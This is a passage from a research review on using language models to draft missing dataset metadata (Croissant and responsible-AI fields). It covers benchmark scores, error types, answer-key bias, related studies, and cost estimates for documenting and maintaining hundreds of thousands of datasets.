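The best score, 0.709, includes half points and leaves out fields that a system correctly left blank, so it does not mean that 71% of the values were right. The difference between the top two systems is within the margin of error. Qwen 3.6, which anyone can download and run, beat some commercial models, so an institution could process confidential documents on its own computers without getting much worse results.

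The average hides large differences between fields. These are the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single pass:

| Field | Score |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0.98 |
| Data collection | 0.94 |
| Limitations | 0.87 |
| Annotation method | 0.84 |
| Collection period | 0.74 |
| Annotator demographics | 0.73 |
| Social impact | 0.70 |
| Biases | 0.66 |
| Labels per item | 0.55 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 0.53 |
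| Licence (core field) | 0.42 |
| Missing data | 0.25 |

The model did best on subjects that nearly every dataset paper discusses, and the three lowest-scoring fields in the table are ones that most papers leave out. For example, only 11 of the 88 test papers had anything on missing data, and the model scored zero whenever it filled in that field for one of the other 77. So part of the difficulty is recognising when a paper doesn't contain an answer.

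### Why a single pass did better than agents

In a single pass, the model receives the whole paper and one set of instructions, and fills in all 30 fields at once. Arda and colleagues also tried four designs that divide the work:

- Parallel specialists: five separate calls to the model each read the whole paper and fill in one group of fields.
- Triage and critique: the model first judges from the section headings which groups of fields the paper is likely to cover. It then extracts the values, makes a second attempt at suspicious blanks, and removes long answers if it can't find a supporting quotation in the paper.
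- Locate, then extract: the model selects relevant passages for each group of fields and reads only those.
- Tool-using agent: the model decides step by step what to search for, check or fill in next.

The researchers tested each design with three models. The single pass scored higher in all 12 comparisons, mainly because the other designs missed more information. When a paper contained the answer to an RAI question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the field blank 2.4% of the time in a single pass and 10.9% to 14.8% of the time in the other designs.

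Some of these designs found the information but did not put it in the right field. The paper on MMLU, for example, says that students collected the exam questions. Two of the parallel specialists recorded this under data collection and annotation method, while the annotator demographics specialist left its field blank. The triage design was deliberately cautious and left more documented fields blank than any other design. It gave no annotation platform for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, although the paper names both the freelance site Upwork and a platform that the authors had built.

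The benchmark is somewhat unfair to agents in how it scores licences. Three of the designs can look up a missing licence on Hugging Face, which would be useful to someone documenting an older dataset. But the answer key contains only what the paper says, so a correct licence from another page scores zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these three designs scored between 0.13 and 0.27 for licences, compared with 0.42 for the single pass and 0.48 for the specialists, both of which read only the paper. The licence is one of 30 fields and explains at most a hundredth of a point of the difference in composite scores. The larger losses were in the RAI fields.

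### What kinds of errors the models made

The volunteers judged the original drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. The most common problems in the other 16.6% were incomplete answers (43.0%) and text in the wrong field (19.5%). Invented content accounted for 9.7% of these flagged ratings, or about 1.6% of all ratings.

Incomplete answers are a fairly mild problem in metadata. One system listed only web scraping as the collection method for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and left out the software and human curators also involved. That answer is true, but a reader might underestimate how much people had shaped the data. Since most responsible-AI fields in existing Croissant files are empty, even a partial answer would usually be an improvement.

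Misplaced text can do more harm, and the low rate of invention makes the problem look smaller than it is. Arda and colleagues found that models tend to fill in fields even when the paper doesn't cover the subject. A model may take a true sentence about the topics in a dataset and enter it as a known bias. The text isn't invented, but readers will believe that the dataset's makers identified a bias. The researchers therefore advise against publishing extracted values for the less reliable fields unless the dataset's makers have approved them.

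### Fields that people interpret differently

Some low scores reflect problems with the schema more than with the models. The volunteers all judged the same drafts against the same papers, so their disagreements about whether a value was correct were often about what the field should contain. Arda and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC₁, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

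| Field | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the dataset keeps changing | 0.96 |
| Filling in of missing values | 0.93 |
| Preprocessing | 0.46 |
| Annotation analysis | 0.45 |
| Publisher | −0.09 |

Agreement was high for yes-or-no questions and for subjects that papers rarely mention, because people could easily agree that the information was absent. It was lowest for the publisher field, which the volunteers interpreted in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.62 on this field in a single pass but only 0.06 when run as a group of specialists. The different instructions probably led the model to interpret "publisher" differently, since it is unlikely to have become that much worse at finding an organisation's name.

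"Annotation analysis" is harder to fix. It could cover agreement between annotators, how the researchers combined the annotators' answers, common mistakes, or all of these, and the information is often spread over several sections. A better model can't remove this ambiguity, but MLCommons could by narrowing the definition or splitting the field, which would also help people who fill it in by hand.

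### Older papers and sparse papers

Older papers were no harder for the models than recent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.756 on papers from 2020 or earlier and 0.754 on those from 2024 and 2025. These are per-paper averages, so they are not directly comparable with the composite score. Paper length, which ranged from 6 to 119 pages, made no difference either.

Sparse documentation lowered the scores. The researchers divided the papers into four groups by how many fields they covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell from 0.789 in the best-documented group to 0.694 in the sparsest, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.748 to 0.620. Sparser papers more often require the model to identify information as missing.

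This is encouraging for older datasets with a detailed paper, but it is little evidence about obscure ones, since even the least popular dataset in the analysis had about 21,900 downloads. Popular datasets might also be easier because they were in the models' training data. Scores did not rise with downloads, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the researchers could not rule it out.

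Old files can also cause technical problems. The test included a 2009 technical report with an outdated kind of font. One of the three PDF-to-text programs tested turned the report's text into nonsense, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to process the result. The other two converted it without trouble. The choice of program made little difference overall, but anyone processing thousands of old papers would need to check for such failures.

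### How far to trust the scores

The answer key began as a model's drafts, and the choice of model affects the scores considerably. To measure this, Arda and colleagues made a second key for ten of the papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. On those ten papers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The researchers therefore left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of their main ranking. The other systems stayed in roughly the same order under both keys.

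Part of the explanation may be that volunteers accept plausible drafts too easily, leaving some of the model's mistakes in the key. Many fields may also have several acceptable answers, only one of which is in the key. In that case 0.709 understates how useful the drafts are, because good answers lose marks when they differ from the key. Both explanations are probably partly true. Both keys also seem to have come from single-pass drafts, which may have given that method a small advantage.

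The automatic scoring of the RAI fields adds further uncertainty. In a check of 200 of GLM-5's decisions, 71.5% matched the human verdict, nearly the same as the 72.0% agreement between two human raters. GLM-5's decision was more favorable than the human one in 45 of the 57 disagreements, so the RAI scores are probably a little too high by human standards.

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test and would probably do better. Within the Qwen3 family, the composite score rose from 0.376 for the smallest model to 0.528 for the largest, and nearly all the improvement came from the RAI fields. Better models should give fewer incomplete and misplaced answers, but they won't help when a paper doesn't contain the information.

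Arda and colleagues recommend using their tool to write drafts that a dataset's authors then check, with extra attention to the fields where models do worst. This works well for a new dataset. For an older one, the checker may be an outsider who has only the paper the tool used. They can correct misplaced text but can't tell whether the paper is right or complete. The experiment with two answer keys also suggests that people who start from a draft may change too little of it. An institution could test for this by having some staff fill in the fields without a draft and comparing the results.

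### Earlier tests and the problem of licences

*CroissantMiner* was the first of these benchmarks to cover all the RAI fields, but researchers had already tested language models on similar tasks. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) introduced a system that writes whole cards in prose from papers and code repositories. Its model cards were longer than those written by people, but the system still invented some content.

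*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) tested two models on 12 papers from scientific data journals. An early version of GPT-3.5 correctly answered 81% of the questions about the datasets, and Flan-UL2, an open model, answered 69%. GPT-3.5 did well on most subjects, including biases and privacy, but got the licence right for only one of the 12 papers. It often mistook the article's licence, which journals print, for the dataset's. Nearly all the false answers came from similar misreadings of the paper rather than from information outside it.

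That kind of mistake is easy to miss because a reader who searches the paper for "CC BY 4.0" will find it and may not notice that the license covers the paper's text rather than the dataset. Someone could then use the dataset commercially without permission.

Licences were still difficult to extract a year later. *MOLE* (Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem, 2025) tested seven models on extracting about 30 details from each of 46 papers on language datasets. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% overall but only 58% on the group that includes the licence and links to the data. All seven models improved when they could also read the page that hosts the dataset. The gain was modest, at 1.6 percentage points for the smallest model, but it confirms that extraction tools should use sources beyond the paper.

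The same researchers later showed in *MeXtract* (Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem, 2025) that small models can do this work if they are trained for it. They used a large model to extract details from about 1,900 papers and trained small models on the results. The best of these scored 73% on an extended version of the benchmark, compared with 57% for the same model before training. The score is not comparable with the 67% in *MOLE*, because the new scoring gave credit for near matches. A model of this size can run on modest hardware, which matters to an archive with many papers and a small budget. However, a small model trained this way also learns the large model's mistakes.

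### What models write when there is little to read

All these tests used papers, which contain plenty of text about a dataset. Many older datasets have only a title and a short description. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) show what can happen in that case. In *Faithful or Findable?*, they had language models write new descriptions for about 1,000 existing datasets in RDF, a format that stores facts as linked statements, and varied the material the models worked from. For 150 of the datasets, they had another model check each claim in the new description against that material. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well a keyword search ranked relevant datasets.

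| Material | Claims with support | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Original metadata, unchanged | Not checked | 0.449 |
| Original metadata only | 53% | 0.478 |
| Original metadata and a statistical profile of the data | 82% | 0.464 |
| Profile only | 70% | 0.336 |
| Full access to the data through search tools | 65% | 0.349 |

The descriptions that were best for search were also the least reliable. When a model had only the old metadata, it added plausible words that people were likely to search for, and nearly half of its claims lacked full support. The checker found a contradiction for only 5% of all claims and too little evidence to judge 33%, so most of the claims without full support weren't necessarily false. Still, a platform that judged new metadata by the number of successful searches would reward models for guessing.

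Giving the language model a profile of the data improved accuracy considerably, so it makes sense to run a structural tool first and pass its output to the model. Full access to the data helped less than one might expect, possibly because the researchers used a different model for that test.

*Less Is More?* (2026) notes that publishers' lack of time has created interest in tools that can write a useful description from a dataset's title alone. A model might guess from a title like "Garden Birds" that the dataset contains photographs of birds, but it could not guess who labelled them or what permissions the photographers gave.

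Asking several models the same question doesn't reliably expose their guesses. In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models drafted documentation for 2,541 models and datasets, using papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. Their drafts were very similar in fields such as ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained little on the subject. When information is scarce, models can produce the same general remarks, so anyone who takes that agreement as confirmation would be most confident about some of the fields with the least evidence.

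No tool in these studies can recover facts that nobody wrote down. A reliable model given only the original BookCorpus paper would leave most RAI fields blank. A program could repeat Bandy and Vincent's counts of duplicates and copyright notices, and Croissant Baker's checksums would reveal identical files in any format it supports. But someone still has to decide what to look for.

SetGo, a tool from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, checks a dataset's metadata before publication and lists the gaps for a person to fill, rather than guessing what is missing. It then writes a Croissant file. In *SetGo*, Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer (2026) describe a session in which a language model uses the tool to prepare a climate dataset. The model asks the scientist for a permanent identifier, a licence and the source of the data, and its instructions forbid it to add any of these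 without the scientist's confirmation.

The researchers applied SetGo to metadata from four scientific fields. SetGo scores metadata using the FAIR principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The scores rose from 52–57% to 81–91%. These gains are weak evidence of how well SetGo works in practice, because the researchers prepared the improved records in advance and scored them by the tool's own rules. They have not yet tested the tool with users.

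The lowest final score was 81%, for a protein dataset whose terms of use did not match any standard licence. SetGo left this mismatch for the institution to review.

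## What retrofitting costs and which datasets justify it

People still have to check the drafts that automatic tools produce and fill the gaps. Their time is the main cost of retrofitting, but hardly anyone has measured it. Most of the available cost figures come from related work, such as curating scientific papers for biology databases.

### The price of one description

*Croissant Baker* states that writing a dataset's metadata by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, citing the user study by Akhtar and colleagues. The volunteers in that study filled in 16 core and RAI fields but did not describe the files or records, which make up most of a Croissant file, so the figure is not the time needed to write the core metadata. The study's results also do not include an analysis of working times, so the range is a rough guide rather than a measurement. It is probably too low for a typical older dataset,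 because the volunteers knew the format and had good documentation to work from.

Language models write drafts for much less. Arda and colleagues calculated the cost per paper from the models' list prices and the amount of text each one processed. Their best system, a single pass with Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $0.126 per paper. Other single-pass systems ranged from $0.008 for DeepSeek V3.2 to $0.269 for Claude Opus 4.7. Designs that split the work into several steps mostly cost more, up to 7.8 times as much as a single pass with the same model, and scored lower. These figures are fairly reliable, but they exclude computing costs for three models run on the researchers' own cluster and the time of the unpaid volunteers who checked the answer key.

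Professional archives can spend far longer on a dataset. *The craft and coordination of data curation* (2022) examines work logs from ICPSR, a large social science archive at the University of Michigan. One log entry, given as an example rather than an average, records ten hours spent writing down a dataset's limitations, which a single RAI field covers. *A dataset for measuring the impact of research data and their curation* (Hemphill, Thomer and colleagues, 2024) provides the hours that ICPSR staff logged for 563 studies, sorted by type of work. Anyone could use these logs to calculate how long trained staff spend on metadata and documentation, which would be a better basis for budgets than the 15 to 30 minutes.

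### What it has cost to make old research data FAIR

Biomedical researchers have more experience with retrofitting than machine learning researchers do, usually to make existing data comply with the FAIR principles. They have described the work in detail but have seldom estimated its cost.

Inau, Dedié and colleagues (2026) describe a typical retrofit in *Lessons learned from implementing FAIRification workflows in diabetes research in Germany*. They worked on a list of 147 items, such as blood pressure and type of diabetes, that a German national research centre wants all its clinical studies to record in the same way. They added a licence, links, missing details such as contact persons, and codes from standard medical vocabularies. The work took several months, partly because the data's owners and the FAIR experts had to meet many times to make decisions. Inau and colleagues give no hours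 or costs, and write that the right amount to invest "remains open to discussion". This was a fairly easy case, since the list contains no patient data and its owners were available.

The EU project FAIRplus retrofitted data from drug research. *Selection of data sets for FAIRification in drug discovery and development* (Alharbi, Gadiya and colleagues, 2022) describes how FAIRplus chose the data, based on work with 15 research projects. Costs depended on access rights and data protection, the available software, the quality of the existing metadata, and skilled staff. In pilot tests, success depended heavily on access to people who knew the data. Alharbi and colleagues warn that lost or badly managed data can make retrofitting impossible.

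Better software would remove only some of these costs. *Towards FAIRification of sensitive and fragmented rare disease patient data* lists 98 problems that 24 European networks faced with their patient registries. Training accounted for 31, technical implementation for 26, legal questions for 20, data modelling for 12 and community matters for 9. Shared instructions may help with training, such as the online "cookbook" of 82 recipes that FAIRplus had published by 2023, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

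Existing cost studies cover work other than documenting older datasets. In *How much does curation cost?*, Karp (2016) calculated that it cost $219 per article to have experts extract findings for EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*. At that price, 500,000 datasets would cost about $110 million, although EcoCyc's curators record much more detail than a metadata file needs. Karp also estimated that curating an article costs 0.088% as much as the research behind it. This comparison supports paying to document datasets that were expensive to make, but not ones that somebody put together in an afternoon.

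Other figures cover data management in general. American researchers spent an average of $29,800 per funded project, or 6% of the grant, on managing and sharing data, according to FASEB, a federation of biology societies. ARL's *RADS expense report* (2024) found that institutions spent an average of $2.5 million a year, including researchers' costs, with a range from about $800,000 to over $6 million. Both figures are for current projects, and neither separates documentation from other data management work.

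The European Commission's *Cost Benefit analysis for FAIR research data* (2019) estimates that the lack of FAIR data costs the EU €10.2 billion a year, a figure that supporters of retrofitting often cite. Even if that estimate is right, it can't show whether documenting a particular old dataset would be worth the money, because it covers all research in 28 countries. *Affording reusable data*, from a University of Zurich project, gives one reason better figures are scarce: researchers find curation costs hard to estimate in advance, partly because the tasks are poorly defined.

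### A calculation for 500,000 datasets

None of these sources estimates the cost of documenting a whole platform. The following calculation is the writer's own and depends on several assumptions:

- There are 500,000 datasets, roughly the number of public ones on Hugging Face in April 2026.
- An hour of a researcher's time costs €43.70 including overhead. *A case study* (2025), which examines what FAIR data could have saved one materials science project, uses this rate for researchers with a doctorate.
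- One person checks each draft of the 20 RAI fields against the paper, which takes between 4.2 minutes and an hour.
- A euro is worth about as much as a dollar, which is close enough for this purpose.

The shortest checking time comes from *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration*, which describes how trained curators reviewed 88,000 articles for a toxicology database. They took 4.2 minutes for each fairly simple article in a test, compared with about 20 minutes for the database's usual articles. A 20-minute check would allow one minute for each of the 20 RAI fields, and an hour would allow three minutes.

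| Task | Time or price per dataset | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 16 fields by hand | 15 to 30 minutes | 125,000 to 250,000 | €5.5 to €10.9 million |
| Draft 30 fields with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.126 | None | $63,000 |
| Check the RAI fields quickly | 4.2 minutes | 35,000 | €1.5 million |
| Check them at one minute per field | 20 minutes | 167,000 | €7.3 million |
| Check them at three minutes per field | 60 minutes | 500,000 | €21.9 million |

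Checking costs far more than drafting in every case. One draft costs about as much as ten seconds of a researcher's time at €43.70 an hour, or half a minute of an assistant's time at €15.30, the rate in *A case study* for an assistant without a doctorate. Cheaper models would therefore save almost nothing overall unless they also made checking faster or unnecessary.

Drafts may not save people time. In *Text-mining-assisted biocuration workflows in Argo*, two curators reported their times with and without automatic suggestions. One was a third faster with them, and the other was a fifth slower. Two people are too few to settle the question, and today's models are much better than the software in that test. Still, a person who checks a draft properly has to read much of what they would read if they started from scratch.

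The assumption that every dataset has a paper is too optimistic. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that only 31% of Hugging Face's datasets had a card with any text. If the same share of today's 500,000 datasets have a usable description, drafting documentation for those would cost about $20,000 and 20-minute checks about €2.3 million. For the other 345,000, somebody would have to find the makers and ask them. The table leaves out the cost of that work and of second opinions. Arda and colleagues had at least three people rate each field, and paying three checkers would triple the cost of checking.

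### New datasets and upkeep

At 32,000 new datasets a month, the current 500,000 would double in about 16 months. Drafting metadata for a month's uploads would cost about $4,000, but checking the drafts at 20 minutes each would take 10,700 hours, or a month's work for around 80 full-time people. A platform that retrofits old datasets without asking more of new uploaders would therefore never catch up.

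People uploading a new dataset can often answer from memory questions that an outsider would have to research. Caufield and colleagues observe that in biomedical research, if uploaders don't apply a standard, the work may fall to curators or to later projects that combine the data. Those people then spend more effort finding the information than the dataset's makers would have spent supplying it.

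Metadata also needs to be kept up to date. When a dataset's files change, *Croissant Baker* can regenerate the structural metadata within seconds, and the `mlcroissant` library can detect a missing file or a renamed column. But no program reliably detects when a statement about bias has gone out of date. If a tenth of the 500,000 datasets changed each year and each needed another 20-minute check, upkeep would cost about €730,000 a year.

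A program can cheaply rename a schema field in every file, but adding a field that asks a new question is expensive because somebody has to answer it for each dataset. One extra minute per dataset, for instance to establish whether it contains synthetic data, would take 8,300 hours and cost €364,000, nearly six times the cost of drafting all the metadata in the first place. Each new field should therefore be important enough to justify that cost.

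Money for this kind of work is hard to find. Dataset curators told Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues that they struggled to secure continued funding for maintenance (*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, 2024). "Fair" in that title refers to the fair treatment of people, not to the FAIR principles. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* (2025) advises the US National Human Genome Research Institute to pay for minimal maintenance of priority datasets and to judge curation grants more on impact than on innovation. Machine learning funders could adopt both practices.

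### Document the most used datasets first

Documentation that takes 20 minutes to write recovers that time if it saves 100 users 12 seconds each. If the dataset has only one user, it has to save that person the full 20 minutes. This simple comparison favours starting with popular datasets. In 2023, 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads on Hugging Face. Spending a 40-hour week on each of them would cost about €143,000, less than a tenth of the cost of the quickest check of every dataset. A week would be enough time to measure the data and write to the makers.

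Use is also uneven at ICPSR, where Hemphill and colleagues found that most studies have fewer than 500 users. They argue that archives should put high-value data first. Hosting platforms are the obvious candidates to pay for retrofitting, since they have the download figures and benefit from a more useful catalogue. Companies that train commercial models on the datasets could reasonably contribute too.

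Ranking datasets by downloads has weaknesses. Popular datasets already tend to be better documented, so an extra hour of documentation work may improve them less. An automated test that fetches the same files every night can inflate the count. Downloads also miss indirect use, such as the 20 or more datasets that include images from Labeled Faces in the Wild. A platform could count derived datasets as well as downloads, but only if their creators name the source.

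The number of users is also a poor measure of how much a dataset could harm the people in it. A rarely downloaded set of medical recordings can do more harm than a popular set of bird photographs. FAIRplus handled this kind of problem by scoring projects from 1 to 4 on societal value, scientific value and technical readiness. The scientific score depended partly on whether the data was unique and whether someone who knew it was available to help. For machine learning datasets, a similar score could add points for sensitive content and for makers who can still be reached. Such scores involve judgement, and Alharbi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict every future use of a dataset.

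### Record fewer fields

A platform could instead cover more datasets in less depth, for example by checking only the eight items that NeurIPS now requires. At one minute per item, this would cost about €2.9 million for all 500,000 datasets, compared with €7.3 million for the 20 fields. Platforms could pay for the drafts and ask uploaders to approve them, but many uploaders of older datasets did not make the data or may no longer be active.

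NeurIPS designed its list for authors who can explain their own choices, so it may not be the best minimum for people documenting datasets they didn't create. Questions about social impact take judgement and are easy to answer vaguely. The licence, the source datasets and the presence of personal information are more likely to determine whether someone can use a dataset. The main loss from such a short list would be details about annotators, which matter a great deal for subjective labels such as hate speech.

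Filling in the missing fields later also adds work, because somebody has to find and read the same paper again. *Initiatives, Concepts, and Implementation Practices of the Findable, Accessible, Interoperable, and Reusable...*, a review of health research, reports that digitising and standardising data in one go is more efficient than working through small parts one at a time. It therefore makes most sense to use a short list of fields for datasets that probably won't be revisited, and to document heavily used ones fully the first time.

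### Mark what nobody knows

A thorough search still leaves gaps, since even the well-documented datasets in *CroissantMiner* lacked about seven of the 20 RAI fields on average. Marking a missing field "unknown" saves the next person from repeating the search.

One word for every gap would hide useful differences. The wording could distinguish at least these cases:

| Entry | What a reader can do next |
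|---|---|
| Not found in the paper (checked March 2026) | Look at other sources or ask the makers |
| Makers asked, and they do not know | Stop searching, or measure the data |
| Makers did not reply | Try another member of the team |
| Does not apply: nobody labelled the data | Nothing |

Software can write the first entry for a few cents. The entry would usually be right, since the best system in the *CroissantMiner* test seldom overlooked information that was in the paper. The second and third entries require correspondence, which the funder must also pay for. The funder could limit this cost by paying for one message and one reminder per dataset.

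The main risk is that "unknown" becomes an easy way to comply. A platform could enter it in every RAI field and report complete coverage. Audits would have to count these entries separately from answers, and conferences should accept them only for facts that a new dataset's creators could not have recorded. Creators may also dislike how a page full of unknowns reflects on their dataset, though that could help if it prompts them to fill some in.

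### Ask users to contribute

Users often learn things about a dataset that its makers never published, such as which labels are wrong. If they could add these to the metadata, the platform would pay only for moderation, and volunteers would do the rest of the work. Hugging Face already invites such help in its template, but many sections have stayed empty.

The 22 volunteers in the *CroissantMiner* project, eight of whom also co-authored the paper, contributed an average of 436 ratings each. Together they made 94 ratings for every paper they checked. At that rate, covering 500,000 datasets would take about 108,000 volunteers. Checking each field once instead of three times would reduce this to around 36,000, still far more than any documentation project has attracted. Volunteers also need supervision. The lead author graded their trial work, gave the harder fields to the more reliable people,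 checked samples throughout and reassigned work when someone dropped out.

Users would probably contribute documentation for datasets that are already popular, so their contributions could support a programme for those datasets but would do little for obscure ones. Users can report what they find in the files, but they usually can't say what annotators earned or whether anyone consented. Some may also have a motive to mislead, for example if they sell a competing dataset. Showing who wrote each statement, and when, would let readers judge how far to trust it.

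### Withdraw the dataset

For some datasets, the sensible choice is to stop distributing them. If nobody asked the people in a dataset for consent, for example, paying for a full description of it may be a waste. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) proposes standard ways to document, identify and communicate a dataset's deprecation, meaning a declaration that people should no longer use it.

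Withdrawing a dataset takes the platform little effort, but researchers can no longer repeat earlier experiments, and teams that built on the data have to find or make a replacement. Existing copies also stay in circulation, as happened with BookCorpus, and may become harder to trace once the original page is gone. The platform should therefore keep a page with the dataset's name, checksums, known descendants and the reason for its withdrawal, even when the other fields aren't worth documenting.

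Missing documentation alone is a poor reason to withdraw a dataset. Withdrawal would penalise small teams and older work, including harmless collections of weather readings or bird photographs. A platform could instead hide datasets with no description and no recent downloads from search results until somebody adds the minimum fields. This would cost almost nothing, and anyone could reverse it. The work of retrofitting would fall to people who want to use the dataset and so have a reason to do it. Potential users might not find a hidden dataset, so links from papers should keep working and users should be able to switch the filter off.
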